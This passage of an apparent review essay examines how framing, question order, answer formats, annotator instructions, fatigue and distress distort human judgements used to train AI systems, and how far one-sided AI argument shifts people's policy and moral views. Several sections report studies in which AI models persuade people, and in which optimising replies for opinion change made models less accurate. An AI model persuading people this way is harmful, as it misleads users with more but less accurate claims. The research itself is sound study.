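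Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. Philosophers' support for this doctrine and a principle about moral luck depended on the order in which they had read the cases, but their support for the principle about acting and failing to act did not. The pattern was reversed among non-philosophers, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman later called this part of the evidence tentative.

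If the effect on principles is real, it complicates Askell's plan to learn people's reasons and use them to predict further answers, since the reasons may partly reflect which case came first. It also complicates reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises principles and judgements until they fit together. Two people who started with different cases could end up with different principles, even if each person's views were coherent.

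### Does expertise help?

Nearly all the early experiments of this kind used laypeople, and philosophers replied that trained philosophers would do better. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, calls this reply the expertise defence. The 2012 study counted against it, because the order effects were about as large for professional philosophers as for the two comparison groups.

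*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether better-qualified or more careful people resist the effects of wording, as a developer might hope annotators would. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated Switch and one other trolley case, in random order, on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. They then answered two problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. One of the two was worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

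Half of the participants were told to reflect. Before answering each case, they had to wait at least 15 seconds and were asked to think of arguments on both sides, variants of the case, and other ways to describe it. Asking people to think of other descriptions comes close to telling them how to avoid a framing effect.

The philosophers showed substantial framing and order effects, no smaller than those of the other academics. The enforced reflection didn't reduce the effects. They were also no smaller among people who already knew about the trolley problem or framing effects, or among those who claimed expertise on these issues.

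The study could have missed a small benefit of expertise. About 250 philosophers read each wording of a given problem, so chance alone can move an estimate of the framing effect by about nine percentage points either way. Fifteen seconds is also a short time to reflect, and philosophers who teach the trolley problem don't usually need to resist framing effects to do their job. But the study would probably have detected a large benefit, and studies of other experts also suggest there isn't one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one in which intelligence analysts were *more* prone to the framing effect in the disease problem than college students, and a meta-analysis in which the type of participant made no significant difference.

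In the same experiment, people who said they had held a stable opinion on the issue beforehand were influenced just as much as everyone else. A developer therefore can't pick out the settled views in a dataset by asking annotators which of their views are settled.

### When the wording is a hint

All of this assumes that the two descriptions give people the same information, which some psychologists deny. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that logically equivalent descriptions can still tell the listener different things, because the listener can learn from which one the speaker chose. A person who calls a glass half empty has probably seen it fuller. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, probably favours operating. A patient who picks up on this and agrees to the operation has made a sensible inference.

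David Mandel, one of the critics McDonald and colleagues list, made a different objection in 2014. He argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, just as someone who says they have two children to feed might have three. On that reading, programme A could save more than 200 people, and programme C, under which at least 400 will die, could save fewer than 200. Choosing A and rejecting C would then be consistent. The framing effect vanished when Mandel stated explicitly that the numbers were exact.

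McDonald and colleagues answer that when frames really are equivalent, framing effects still show that people's judgements are unreliable. That is correct, but it doesn't establish how many of the frames in the 146 experiments readers understood as equivalent. Requiring equal expected value ensures only that the frames are equivalent when read literally. Their figure of 0.22 therefore probably includes some reasonable inferences as well as mistakes.

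Some results hold up against both objections. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to consider two choices about money together. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When another group of 86 people saw the combined amounts, all of them chose the better pair. No hint in the wording could justify choosing the worse one. Although the example is about money, it shows how people can reject the combined result of choices that each looked sensible alone, which matters because annotators nearly always make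 choices one at a time.

Differences in information also cannot explain the effect of order on people's judgements of principles, to the extent that the effect is real, because everyone had read the same cases by the time Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect. It is less clear whether information explains the results for people familiar with framing effects. These people had every reason to know that the experimenter's choice of words was not a recommendation, but they may still have read "200" as "at least 200".

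Even if Sher and McKenzie are right that people are responding sensibly to a hint, the answers can still be misleading as training data. Suppose a developer's instructions describe every refusal as "protecting the user", and annotators reasonably conclude that the developer likes refusals. Their ratings will then repeat the developer's opinion, and the reward model will learn it as if it were people's own preference. In a debate, the hints would come from debaters who each want to win, so a judge who remembers this has good reason to discount the hints.

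### Choosing, pricing and scoring

The way people have to reply can matter as much as the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding of 1971, which psychologists call preference reversal, came from bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94, yet many people who chose the safer one put a higher price on the riskier one. The usual explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the largest amount on offer and adjust it too little for the risk. When choosing between the bets, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. Neither procedure is obviously the right way to find out which bet someone prefers.

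AI developers can likewise ask annotators to score each output separately or to say which of two is better. Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover compared the two methods in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). They found that the preferences implied by the separate scores disagreed with the direct comparisons about 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. People tended to give higher scores to denser answers, but to prefer the more accurate answer when comparing two.

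The 60% figure overstates how much the format changed people's minds. Two responses that both score 5 out of 7 are tied, even if the annotator would pick one of them when asked. People also give different answers even when the format stays the same. By the estimate given earlier, two answers from the same person to one of the most divisive kidney choices would differ about 24% of the time. A fair test would have the same people score the responses twice and compare them twice, then check whether scores disagree with comparisons more often than repeated scores or repeated comparisons disagree with each other.

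Researchers also disagree about whether scores or comparisons are more useful. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers on human feedback. The recent papers often used comparisons, usually between two outputs but sometimes between as many as nine. But the review also describes two studies, from 2017 and 2018, that found scores more useful than paired comparisons.

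The labels on a scale also affect the answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several practitioners who survey social media users about individual posts found it hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Asking whether a post was "worth your time", for example, is so undemanding that it barely separates good posts from very good ones. To deal with this, one YouTube survey offered more choices at the top of the scale: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

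The practitioners also got significantly different answers when they asked "Is this post good for the world?" instead of "Do you like this post?", or whether a post would make people angry instead of whether it made the user angry. The questions in each pair mean different things, so these are not framing effects in the strict sense. The more ordinary risk is that a developer may write whichever question comes to mind first and assume that the others would have produced the same data.

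### Answers that people can't give

Kirk and colleagues note that most comparison tasks don't let annotators say that neither output is good. They think this may be a particular problem for judging harm. If a person asks how to poison a neighbour's dog and both outputs explain how, the annotator has to pick one as better.

The effect of leaving out a "don't know" option is harder to notice. Suppose 100 annotators compare outputs A and B. Sixty have a view, and 45 of those favour A. The other 40 have no view but must choose one. If they choose at random, A gets about 65 votes, and the fitted reward gap is about 0.62, compared with 1.10 among the people with a view, so a fairly clear preference looks mild. If all 40 choose the output on the left, and B is always on the left, A gets only 45 votes and loses. Shuffling the positions would make those 40 votes random between A and B, but the data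 still wouldn't show that 40 people had no view.

The example is invented, and real annotators without a view will behave less neatly. But it shows why researchers shouldn't study order and answer format separately. When people have fewer ways to decline to answer, more of the result depends on things like position.

### Instructions that define the right answer

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a form of survey research, because it collects, filters and combines people's judgements, and that developers should hold it to that field's standards. They focus on how developers select and instruct annotators, and support their argument with a critical reading of OpenAI's public reports and documentation from 2017 onwards.

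D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short in four areas. The first is construct validity, meaning whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. The second is defining the population. Unlike pollsters, developers who hire contractors often can't say whose opinions their sample represents. The third and fourth are how developers combine the answers and how they interpret the result. Developers tell annotators in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out disagreements or merge them into one label. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that this produces a narrow moral position, although people often describe it as human preferences in general.

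Booth put the complaint more bluntly a few months earlier in *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy* (2025), a post for CNTR, a research centre at Brown University. She wrote that it is not uncommon for companies to screen annotators for agreeable preferences and then tell them what their preferences should mean.

Companies have good reason to define "helpful" for annotators, who would otherwise each supply their own definition. Survey researchers define their terms too, but a survey question normally leaves the answer to the respondent, while annotation instructions may dictate it. If annotators are told that safety comes before helpfulness, choosing the safer output shows that they understood the rule, but not how they would make the trade-off themselves. D'Alonzo and colleagues describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, the work of applying a company's policy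 on what users may see. Paying people to apply a policy is fine as long as nobody presents the results as a measurement of public values. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that developers disclose too little about RLHF to allow a meaningful evaluation of deployed systems that takes differing values into account.

Reading documents can show that instructions limit the answers, but not how much the answers would change under different instructions. *Helpful or Safe* (2026) gives indirect evidence of how much could depend on the criterion. It uses three reward models to rescore 500 pairs of outputs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preference labels. Two general-purpose models agreed with the existing labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs. A third, which scored only safety, agreed on 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The labels therefore reflect one particular trade-off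 between helpfulness and safety, and a developer who asked mainly about safety would have collected quite different data. Because the scorers were models, the result doesn't show how human annotators would respond to a change of instructions.

Every RLHF method assumes some account of how people choose. Someone comparing two clips of a player in a game, for example, might judge by the points scored in each clip or by how good the player's decisions were, and a lucky player can score well despite bad decisions. If the developer assumes one and people do the other, the reward model learns the wrong thing. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of getting people to choose as the developer assumes: showing them the quantities that the assumed account relies on, training them to follow it, and changing the wording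 of the question. All three significantly changed the preferences that people expressed.

The researchers present this as a way to get better data, and for their tasks it probably is. They say they don't want to change what people value, only how people turn those values into answers. This distinction makes sense when a person has a goal in mind and only needs to know whether to report on luck or on skill. It is harder to apply to the gift of medicine or books. If the annotator's preference is constructed, a new question may change the preference as well as the report of it, and a developer would see the same change in the data whether the preference changed or only the report did.

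## Does fatigue change judgements about values?

Annotators may compare outputs for hours, and someone judging debates may read several long exchanges in a row. If tiredness changes their answers, a reward model trained on those answers will partly reflect how long they had been working. Tired people might answer carelessly, default to whichever answer takes the least effort, or hold different values while they are tired.

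Suppose that 70 in 100 rested annotators prefer output A, which answers a risky request, to output B, which refuses it. The fitted reward gap is 0.85. Now suppose that 20 of the 100 are tired:

- If they choose at random, A gets about 66 votes and the gap shrinks to 0.66. A still wins, and would on any question where most rested people prefer it.
- If they refuse whenever they can't be bothered to think, A gets 56 votes and the gap falls to 0.24. On a more divided question, B would win.
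- If tiredness makes them care more about safety, they also choose B, and the votes look the same as if they had fallen back on a default.

Shuffling the outputs' positions corrects for a default such as always picking the one on the left, but not for a default that depends on content, such as refusing.

### The parole judges

The most famous evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which studied 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges on prisoners' requests, mostly for parole. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Two food breaks split the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and nearly zero by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after the break.

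Parole decisions depend partly on values, because the judge has to weigh a prisoner's liberty against a risk to other people. Danziger and colleagues suspected that tired judges were defaulting to refusal, which leaves things as they are and seemed to take less work. The judges spent an average of 7.4 minutes on requests they granted and 5.2 on those they refused, and their written verdicts were about 90 and 47 words long, respectively. These figures don't rule out a change in values, because judges who had become less forgiving would also issue more of the short refusals.

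Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, pointed out that the conclusion depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. They looked at 227 further decisions and interviewed people involved in the hearings, including lawyers and a judge. Their main objection, according to Glöckner (2016) in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, was that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took lawyers into account, but Glöckner notes that they did not say whether it was still as steep.

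Glöckner objected that the effect is too large to be plausible. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a d of 1.96, well above even the 1.2 of the original disease problem. He showed with a simulation that a judge whose standards never change could produce much of this decline. The simulated judge has an hour per session, grants 36% of requests on their merits, and takes longer over those she grants. She can tell roughly how long the next case will take, and if it won't fit, she leaves it until after the break. When five minutes remain, only 12% of the cases that deserve a grant would fit, compared with 46% of the others. About 13% of the cases she hears at that point therefore succeed, instead of 36%. The longer cases she puts off come first in the next session, which raises the success rate just after the break.

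This explanation is only partly convincing. According to Danziger and colleagues, the judges knew nothing about the next case when they decided to take a break. When Glöckner removed this foresight from his simulation, the decline was only about 15 percentage points, and it appeared only if he also dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original researchers had done. His simulated sessions also began with a success rate of about 45%, not 65%. He concluded that the original study overestimated the effect of case order, but he didn't claim there was none.

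Newer data from the same setting support that view. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 parole rulings and found that the success rate fell from about 60% to about 30% within a session. On the same conversion, that is a d of about 0.7, roughly a third of the original effect. Prisoners heard later were indeed less likely to have a lawyer, but this did not explain the decline. The researchers also tested several predictions of Glöckner's explanation and found little support for it. After they adjusted for the details of each case, each additional case since the last break lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by about 1.4 percentage points.

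Case order therefore probably affects these judges, though much less than the 2011 study suggested. The new study is not fully independent, since two of its four authors also worked on the first. It also can't show whether the cause is tiredness, hunger or bad mood. Meier and colleagues mention a study of asylum judges that found the opposite pattern, with earlier applicants *less* likely to succeed.

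### Does self-control run out?

Danziger and colleagues drew on the theory of ego depletion. According to this theory, making decisions and controlling oneself use up a limited mental resource, so people do worse on the next task that needs it. If the theory were right, we would expect fatigue to affect many kinds of judgement.

Large replications have found little or no effect. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues' *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and found a d of 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2021) tested about 3,500 people in 36 laboratories and found a d of 0.06, which was not statistically significant. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) tested 1,775 people in 12 laboratories and found the largest effect of the three, a small but significant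 d of 0.10, which rose to 0.16 without participants who might have been answering at random.

If opinion would otherwise be evenly split, a d of 0.10 means that about 52% choose an option in one group and 48% in the other. This effect is about half the size of the average framing effect in moral judgement after correction for publication bias. But these experiments measured performance on short laboratory tasks. In the 12-laboratory study, for example, people did a Stroop task (typically naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour) and then a test of eye-movement control. The results are evidence against a general resource that brief effort can drain, but they can't show how four hours of annotation affects someone's judgements about fairness.

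### Decision fatigue at work

Researchers have also looked for decision fatigue in work records. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including 13 on healthcare, five on financial analysis and two on the courts. In one of these articles, a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, financial analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb.

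Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, argue that most such studies are weak evidence. Researchers usually found a pattern first and then attributed it to fatigue, which can explain almost any pattern. For example, fatigue could explain both why doctors prescribe more antibiotics later in the day and why surgeons become more reluctant to recommend an operation. In many studies, different kinds of patient may also have been scheduled at different times of day.

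Andersson and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by studying nurses at a Swedish telephone advice service, who rate the urgency of each call on a five-point scale. They used a first set of 203,100 judgements to find fair comparisons, and a journal accepted their plan before they carried out the main analysis. One comparison was between nurses near the end of a shift and nurses who had just started, during the hours when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Callers reach nurses more or less at random, so both groups get similar calls. The other comparison was between judgements before and after breaks during intense runs of calls. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give their own most common rating more often, and that they would rate calls as more urgent to be safe.

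Neither prediction held. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect. This is strong evidence against a large effect, but not against a very small one, because the prediction allowed for a wide range of effect sizes. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue might have weaker effects, or matter in other settings.

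Annotation may be such a setting. Andersson and colleagues based their predictions on a theory that people weigh the effort of gathering information against the benefit of a better decision. A nurse who misjudges a call may endanger a patient, while an annotator who picks the worse of two chatbot answers will probably never hear about it. If the theory is right, annotators should reduce their effort sooner than nurses do.

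### Long questionnaires

Survey researchers have a more modest account of what tired people do. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick described some survey respondents as satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon had coined for settling on an option that is good enough. To answer a question well, a person has to understand it, recall what is relevant, combine this into a judgement and express it in the terms offered. People who satisfice skip some of these steps or do them superficially. They may choose the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the question states, give every item in a list the same rating, say "don't know", or pick at random. Krosnick expected people to satisfice more when the question is hard, when they find such thinking difficult, and when they have little motivation.

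Satisficing includes both careless answers and defaults. It can happen without any change in values and without a mental resource running out, since a bored person may satisfice with plenty of energy left. A satisficing annotator might choose the longer answer because length is easy to see. Satisficing is also one possible reason some participants in the kidney experiments came to rely on fewer features over the sessions.

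The best way to measure the effect of a survey's length is to ask the same questions early for some people and late for others, assigned randomly. Otherwise, researchers can't separate the effect of fatigue from differences between the early and late questions. Dahyeon Jeong and colleagues used this method in a 2023 study of household surveys that took two to three hours. An extra hour of interviewing made people 10–64% more likely to skip a question, depending on the type of question. It also lowered their reported total spending on food by about 25%, because they left items out.

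This is stronger evidence than the parole study because the researchers controlled the order. But the questions were about possessions and spending, and the main sign of fatigue was that people skipped questions, which most annotators can't do.

Elections offer evidence about questions that do involve values. Meier and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Augenblick and Nicholson, which found that voters were more likely to choose the status quo the more decisions they had already made on the same ballot. It looks as if they were falling back on a default, since people's values are unlikely to change while they fill in a ballot, though not everyone who chooses the status quo is tired.

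### Do tired people hold different values?

There is much less evidence that fatigue changes what people value. Meier and colleagues cite two studies, from 2014 and 2017, in which people who took part in experiments late in the day made less moral or less altruistic choices. But someone who gives away less money in the evening may still believe that generosity is right and find it harder to act generously. Annotators judge what others should do, usually without having to give anything up themselves, so weaker willpower would not necessarily change their answers. Time of day is also a poor measure of fatigue. Andersson and colleagues decided against using it because different kinds of patient called at different times.

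Mood may matter more than fatigue. Meier and colleagues also cite studies in which judges ruled more harshly on hot days and after their college football team lost. These findings are closer to a temporary change in values, or at least in how severely people apply them, although a judge in a bad mood may also put less effort into looking for reasons to be lenient.

To tell whether fatigue changes people's values or only makes them default to the easier answer, researchers would need a task in which the harsher answer takes more work. Suppose a judge had to write a page of reasons for each refusal but could grant a request with a signature. If tired judges then granted more requests, they would be avoiding effort. If they still refused more, they would probably have become harsher. None of the parole studies allowed this comparison, because refusing was always easier.

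### Distressed annotators

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that an annotator's state of mind could alter training data. They are concerned with prolonged distress, not ordinary tiredness. Journalists and researchers have reported that people who label violent and abusive material for AI companies often have heavy workloads, insecure contracts and little psychological support. Annotators who compare model outputs may also do this labelling for the same contractor, or may see distressing prompts about abuse or self-harm in the comparisons themselves.

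Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that annotators under this kind of strain come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately, validate them without reservation, mirror their emotions and delay advice. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this, and that most reports of strain come from safety labelling and content moderation.

A small shift in annotators' judgements could matter because reinforcement learning can enlarge it. Suppose a fraction f of the judgements come from annotators under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The overall probability then rises by f × δ. If f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the gap between the two answers' fitted rewards rises from zero to 0.12. At the theoretical optimum of reinforcement learning, that gap multiplies the odds that the model gives the comforting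 answer instead of the other by e^(0.12/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If τ were 0.1, the odds would more than triple. All these values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Collecting more judgements under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Comparing annotators might not reveal it, because those who work for the same employer, on the same schedule and with the same upsetting material may shift in the same way and still agree.

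Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list several signs that an audit could look for:

- an annotator's preferences drift during a session, or as their exposure to distressing material builds up;
- the drift is greater on sensitive topics, or after a run of sensitive prompts;
- annotators who share working conditions shift at the same time, for example when the amount of sensitive material suddenly increases.

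The fatigue hypothesis would look weaker if preferences stayed stable, or if any drift disappeared once researchers accounted for changes in the prompts, the AI model or the instructions.

Available datasets rarely allow such a test. They normally contain the prompts, the outputs and the annotators' choices, and often the time of each choice, but they don't always identify the annotator. If they don't, a researcher who sees preferences change during an afternoon can't tell whether people changed their answers or different people started work. Even with identities and times, a researcher can only guess at sessions and breaks from the time between choices. To connect the drift to distress, a researcher would need records of workload, breaks and what each person had seen before, which developers usually don't release. The missing information also makes ordinary tiredness hard to study.

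The paper also plans a pilot study that needs no data about annotators. It would take three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, from different stages of training and measure how comforting their answers are. This would test whether the proposed measures work, but the paper acknowledges that it couldn't show that strain affects annotators. Another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons used to train Tulu 3. Finding the comforting style in a commercial model would also be weak evidence of strain, because its developer may have wanted that style, and rested annotators may also think that someone who is grieving needs comfort before advice.

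### Tired judges of debates

None of the studies described here measured fatigue in people who judge AI debates, so we can only infer its effect on them. Debates may be more tiring to judge than ordinary comparisons, because the judge has to follow an argument over many turns. Irving and colleagues worried that even rested judges would lose track of the argument in a long debate.

The consequences would depend on how tired judges decide. If they chose at random, honest debaters would win less reliably, but no particular answer would benefit. If they fell back on their prior beliefs, they would reward whichever debater agreed with them. If they sided with whoever spoke last, the result would depend on the order of speeches. Researchers could test this by giving the same debates to some judges early in a session and to others late. On questions of fact, they could check whether the late judges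 made more errors and whether those errors tended in one direction. On value-laden questions, they could still detect a consistent difference between the groups, but they would have no correct answers to show which group had judged better.

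## How far can one-sided argument from an AI move people's answers?

Wording, order and tiredness can change an answer without anyone arguing for it. An AI system can also argue for an answer, and a person chatting with one rarely hears the other side. Researchers who study debate set up the same situation as a comparison. In this setup, which they call consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer in front of a judge, and nobody opposes it.

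How far an AI system moves people depends on whether researchers measure factual beliefs, policy attitudes, moral judgements or behaviour. Policy attitudes and moral judgements are closest to the value-laden questions that developers ask, but factual beliefs and behaviour help to explain how shifts in them happen.

### Attitudes to policies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, people who had talked with a model finished 9.4 points closer to its position than a control group that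 had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points. As with framing effects, these averages don't show how many people changed their answers.

Conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than reading a single 200-word message, so the message alone must have moved them about seven points. An annotator who reads one argument before choosing is closer to the single-message case. Training a model with ten times as much computation was associated with only about 1.6 more points, and giving the model information about the person added 0.4 points.

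An earlier experiment suggested that personal information matters much more. In Salvi and colleagues' *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about participants, the odds that they moved towards its position were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. If half of the participants would have moved towards a human opponent, about 65% would have moved towards GPT-4. Without the personal information, the odds were 21.3% higher, which was not statistically significant. But each condition had only 150 debates, and the confidence interval for the 81.7% figure runs from 26.3% to 161.4%. The estimate of 0.4 points is probably the better guide, because it comes from a far larger sample and directly compares models with and without the information.

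AI systems can also change which candidate people prefer in an election, though this preference may be more settled than their view of a policy they seldom think about. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than researchers typically find for video advertisements, even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

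*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points more than this control, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI models moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who opposed the policy at the start, 48% ended up supporting it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% in the groups that talked with a person.

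The debaters had prepared for hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching that included practice against the AI raised their effect to 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance. The AI normally wrote nearly 300 words per message and replied almost at once. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

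### More claims, more errors

The limit also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups of people and versions of the AI, the total number of claims predicted how far participants moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Similarly, in the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

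An automated check, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. But the conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

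One of these tests closely resembles RLHF. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model produced at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. For two openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell even though the scoring rewarded only opinion change and did not reward false claims.

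False claims were probably a side effect of this pressure, not the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Rewarding an AI consultant for winning verdicts is therefore likely to make it somewhat less accurate, even if lying gives it no advantage.

Participants in the 2026 experiments could rarely tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. This doesn't contradict the central claim of *AI safety via debate*, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because there was no opponent to refute the partner. But it suggests that we can't expect a judge in a consultancy to refute false claims alone.

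One-sided argument can also correct mistakes. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced people's endorsement of conspiracy theories by 20% on average. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a later study in which AI persuaded people to *adopt* such theories. So movement towards the AI's position is not, by itself, evidence that someone's judgement has become worse.

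### Moral judgements

New facts can reasonably change someone's attitude to a policy, but there is less room for this in the trolley problem, because the description already states who will live and who will die. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one of these answers before asking about the Switch case or a version of the Push case.

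Among participants who knew that the advice on the Push case came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing after reading advice in favour, and 25% after reading advice against. This 38-point gap is nearly four times the size of a typical framing effect corrected for publication bias. Participants who thought the advice came from a human moral adviser moved by a similar amount or slightly more.

The true effect is probably smaller than reported, because Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. This excluded people who had skimmed the advice, who were the least likely to be influenced by it. The study also had no group without advice, so it can compare people given opposite advice but can't show how far each piece of advice moved them.

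Later experiments found a similar pattern. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), approval of pushing was 70% or 27%, depending on the advice. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024), Ikeda studied 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. The advice didn't affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were harder to move. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) studied 6,896 people in 12 countries and found that they trusted human advisers more but still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice.

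In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants reversed a moral judgement after an AI argued against it. The AI's argument may not explain all of these reversals, because 8–20% of the people in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study changed their answers to similar dilemmas without hearing any argument.

The advice influenced people even when it came without reasons. In the 2025 follow-up, 77% of people approved of pushing when ChatGPT only recommended it and 70% when it gave an argument, a difference that was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues found that in everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others, an AI that gave good reasons was no more persuasive than one that gave none, although absurd reasons may have weakened its influence. Whether the AI had given good or bad advice earlier in the experiment also made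 no difference.

This differs from the policy experiments, where the number of factual claims predicted persuasion. The experiments had very different designs, but one possible explanation is that many people have no firm view on an unfamiliar moral dilemma and treat a confident recommendation as a hint about the right answer. If so, an AI consultant could influence a judge's verdict on a moral question merely by taking a side. In a debate, the two recommendations would at least conflict. The side an AI takes can also change when a developer updates the model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two trolley cases became more utilitarian, meaning more concerned with the total good and harm, between versions.

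Two studies tested whether conversations change people's wider moral outlook. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of two versions of GPT-4o before answering again. One version always reasoned from moral rules, the other from overall consequences. The two groups then differed by a d of 0.90 in how strongly they followed rules and 0.98 in how strongly they followed consequences. On the conversion used earlier for framing effects, a d of 0.90 would turn an even split into 69% in one group and 31% in the other.

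Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the principles. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas that they had discussed, and may just have remembered what they decided. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, was a better test because participants also rated 11 policies that the AI had never mentioned. A control group answered the dilemmas without an AI. Lyu and colleagues estimate that talking with the rule-based version made people more attached to rules, which in turn made them less favourable to ten of the policies. The version that reasoned from consequences had no such effect. These estimates cover only the conversation's effect on ratings through people's moral outlook, not the overall difference between the groups' ratings. They would be misleading if something else influenced both the outlook and the ratings.

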